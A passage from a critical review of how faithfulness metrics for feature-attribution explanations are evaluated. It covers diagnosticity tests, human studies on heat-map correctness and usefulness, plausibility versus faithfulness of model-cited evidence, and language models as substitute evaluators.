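diagnosticity = P(score prefers u | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they paired explanations from LIME, gradient methods and word deletion with random numbers and assumed that the random numbers were worse. If that assumption is wrong for a small share ε of the pairs, they prove, the result is off by at most ε. These are the averages over three datasets, in per cent, with the number of times the model has to run for each explanation:

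| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Confidence as words are added back | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Confidence as words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and are cheap to compute. That is reasonable as a choice among these six. But tossing a coin would give 50 per cent, and even comprehensiveness failed to prefer the explainer to random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs. (The last row looks worse than it is. Deleting one word rarely changes the label with either explanation, and a tie counts as a failure.)

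The assumption about random numbers is also doubtful. One explainer in the pool averages the gradient, a method that found only 41 per cent of the single planted tokens in IMDB reviews with BERT. Its explanation of a given text may easily be no better than noise, so ε may not be small. Including word deletion and LIME in the pool also favours scores that delete words, for the same reason that LIME did well in ERASER.

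The test also doesn't match how researchers use the scores. They usually want to choose between LIME and SHAP, and a score that can distinguish both from noise may be useless for choosing between them. Chan and colleagues suggest that future tests use transparent models such as linear regression, so that the better explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does something similar for explanations written in sentences. It edits a model so that researchers have grounds for saying which explanation is more faithful.

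### Computed scores and human decisions about images

A score that picks out faithful explanations might still be a poor guide to whether they help people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by asking 320 people on Prolific to decide whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Participants saw the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, some visual help. The photos included some the classifier had labelled correctly, some it had labelled wrongly and some altered to fool it.

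On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 72.4 per cent of the time. With heat maps from two explainers, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, they were right 72.6 and 73.9 per cent of the time. With a heat map from a program that finds the main object in a photo independently of the classifier, they were right 72.1 per cent of the time. Three similar photos from the training data helped more than any heat map, with 76.1 per cent right. On photos of dog breeds, people did no better with any form of help than with the confidence alone.

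For photos the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers compared people's accuracy with three computed scores for each heat map. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 for everything else, so a high-scoring heat map was hardly more helpful than a low-scoring one. People could often recognise the object even when the heat map highlighted the wrong place.

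This is weaker evidence against computed scores than it appears. All three scores measure how well the heat map matches a box a person drew around the object, so they measure plausibility, as overlap with annotators' words does. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test sufficiency or comprehensiveness. For some photos, as few as two people judged each heat map, and such noisy averages reduce any correlation. We can't infer from this result how well faithfulness scores for text predict what readers do.

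### How correct an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues avoided having to choose a computed score by setting the correctness of each explanation themselves. Their 200 participants, recruited on Prolific, predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve was a random line of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 of them. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so participants needed the heat map to know where to look. The heat map showed only the location, so it couldn't reveal the class.

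For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the true one. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule |
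|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a difference of ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would matter. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with heat maps that were 70 per cent correct than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower with maps that were 55 per cent correct. When correctness dropped from 85 to 70 per cent, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 14.2. When it dropped from 100 to 85 per cent, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so it is unclear whether small errors in the maps reduce accuracy. Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of ten points or more between 70 and 55 per cent.

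They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent correctness, below which further errors stop mattering. A simpler reading is that participants' accuracy fell steadily until it was close to the level of guessing. It fell by about the same amount in each of the first two steps, and at 70 per cent correctness it was already within five points of that level.

The averages also obscure large differences between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent right, but many of the others stayed near chance, so a high faithfulness score can't guarantee that readers will understand the model. When the heat maps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

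Participants who predicted the AI accurately could not always describe what it did. Of the 23 accurate participants, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern, and two said they had found no pattern or mentioned only the heat map. The 11 who didn't describe the peaks and valleys may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe.

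Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. When the heat maps were 100 per cent correct, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heat maps were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed, although that group's accuracy was close to chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heat maps were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly near zero when they weren't. If this holds more widely, ratings are least informative when an explanation is wrong.

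Every group saw a heat map, so we can't tell from the study whether the worst ones were useless or misleading. The study also measured correctness as overlap in time, and a 70 per cent overlap can't be converted into a comprehensiveness score. The results might also differ for text, where a highlight that is two words off still falls on a word with a meaning. That could help readers work out the right word or make them confident in a wrong one.

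### Plausibility against faithfulness

Banerjee and colleagues found that when justifications were in English, the evidence usually overlapped more with human annotations, but masking it changed fewer answers. They see this as a trade-off. The language of the justifications changed the models' accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Rewording the prompt changed the results far less than switching the language did.

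They also ran the opposite test, keeping the evidence and masking everything else. With English justifications, the model kept its original label more often in all 24 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi sentence pairs, it did so 39 per cent of the time instead of 25. On its own, this would count as an improvement in faithfulness. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two results together reveal a tidy summary written after the fact, because the evidence can support the label but the model doesn't need it. That may be right, but redundancy in the text would produce the same pattern. The percentages are also suspiciously low. Random guessing among three labels would recover the original a third of the time, so the model may have been falling back on a default answer when it received fragments.

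The figures also don't support the word "trade-off", which suggests that models give up faithfulness in exchange for plausibility. In the eight comparisons where overlap with human annotations fell, faithfulness by the masking test fell too. The largest gain in overlap, 0.25, came with a loss of only 0.06 in the masking test, and the largest loss in the masking test, 0.48, came with a gain in overlap of only 0.05. It is safer to conclude that overlap doesn't indicate whether the evidence mattered to the model. The experiment concerns evidence that the models themselves cite, so it doesn't show whether LIME or SHAP would have the same problem.

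### Language models in place of participants

Pando used language models instead of human participants. Zhong and colleagues chose a strong model as the reader so that a bad result would be due to the tool and not the reader's limitations. This makes sense for measuring how much information a tool provides, but it makes the reader less like an ordinary person. The main results include no human predictors, so we can't tell whether people would rank the tools in the same order.

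People and language models probably read explanations differently. Schuff and colleagues' workers overrated long words, but a model that receives the scores as numbers can't be misled by coloured areas. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 participants described only the heat map, not the curve beneath it. A language model may also make mistakes that people don't, such as relying on prior knowledge of film reviews when the explanation should have corrected it.

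*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* comes closer to a proper check because it gave people and language models the same task. But agreement on models' written explanations of their answers wouldn't show that a language model interprets a heat map as a person does. Similar average accuracy wouldn't be enough either, because people and a language model could both get 70 per cent right but make mistakes on different texts. The explainer that scores best with the language model could then differ from the one that scores best with people.

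Baer and colleagues have published their participants' answers and the code that generates the curves, so anyone could easily test whether a language model can stand in for people in evaluating attributions. The model would do the same task at all four levels of correctness. If it still got 90 per cent right with heat maps that left people close to guessing, it would be a poor substitute for them.
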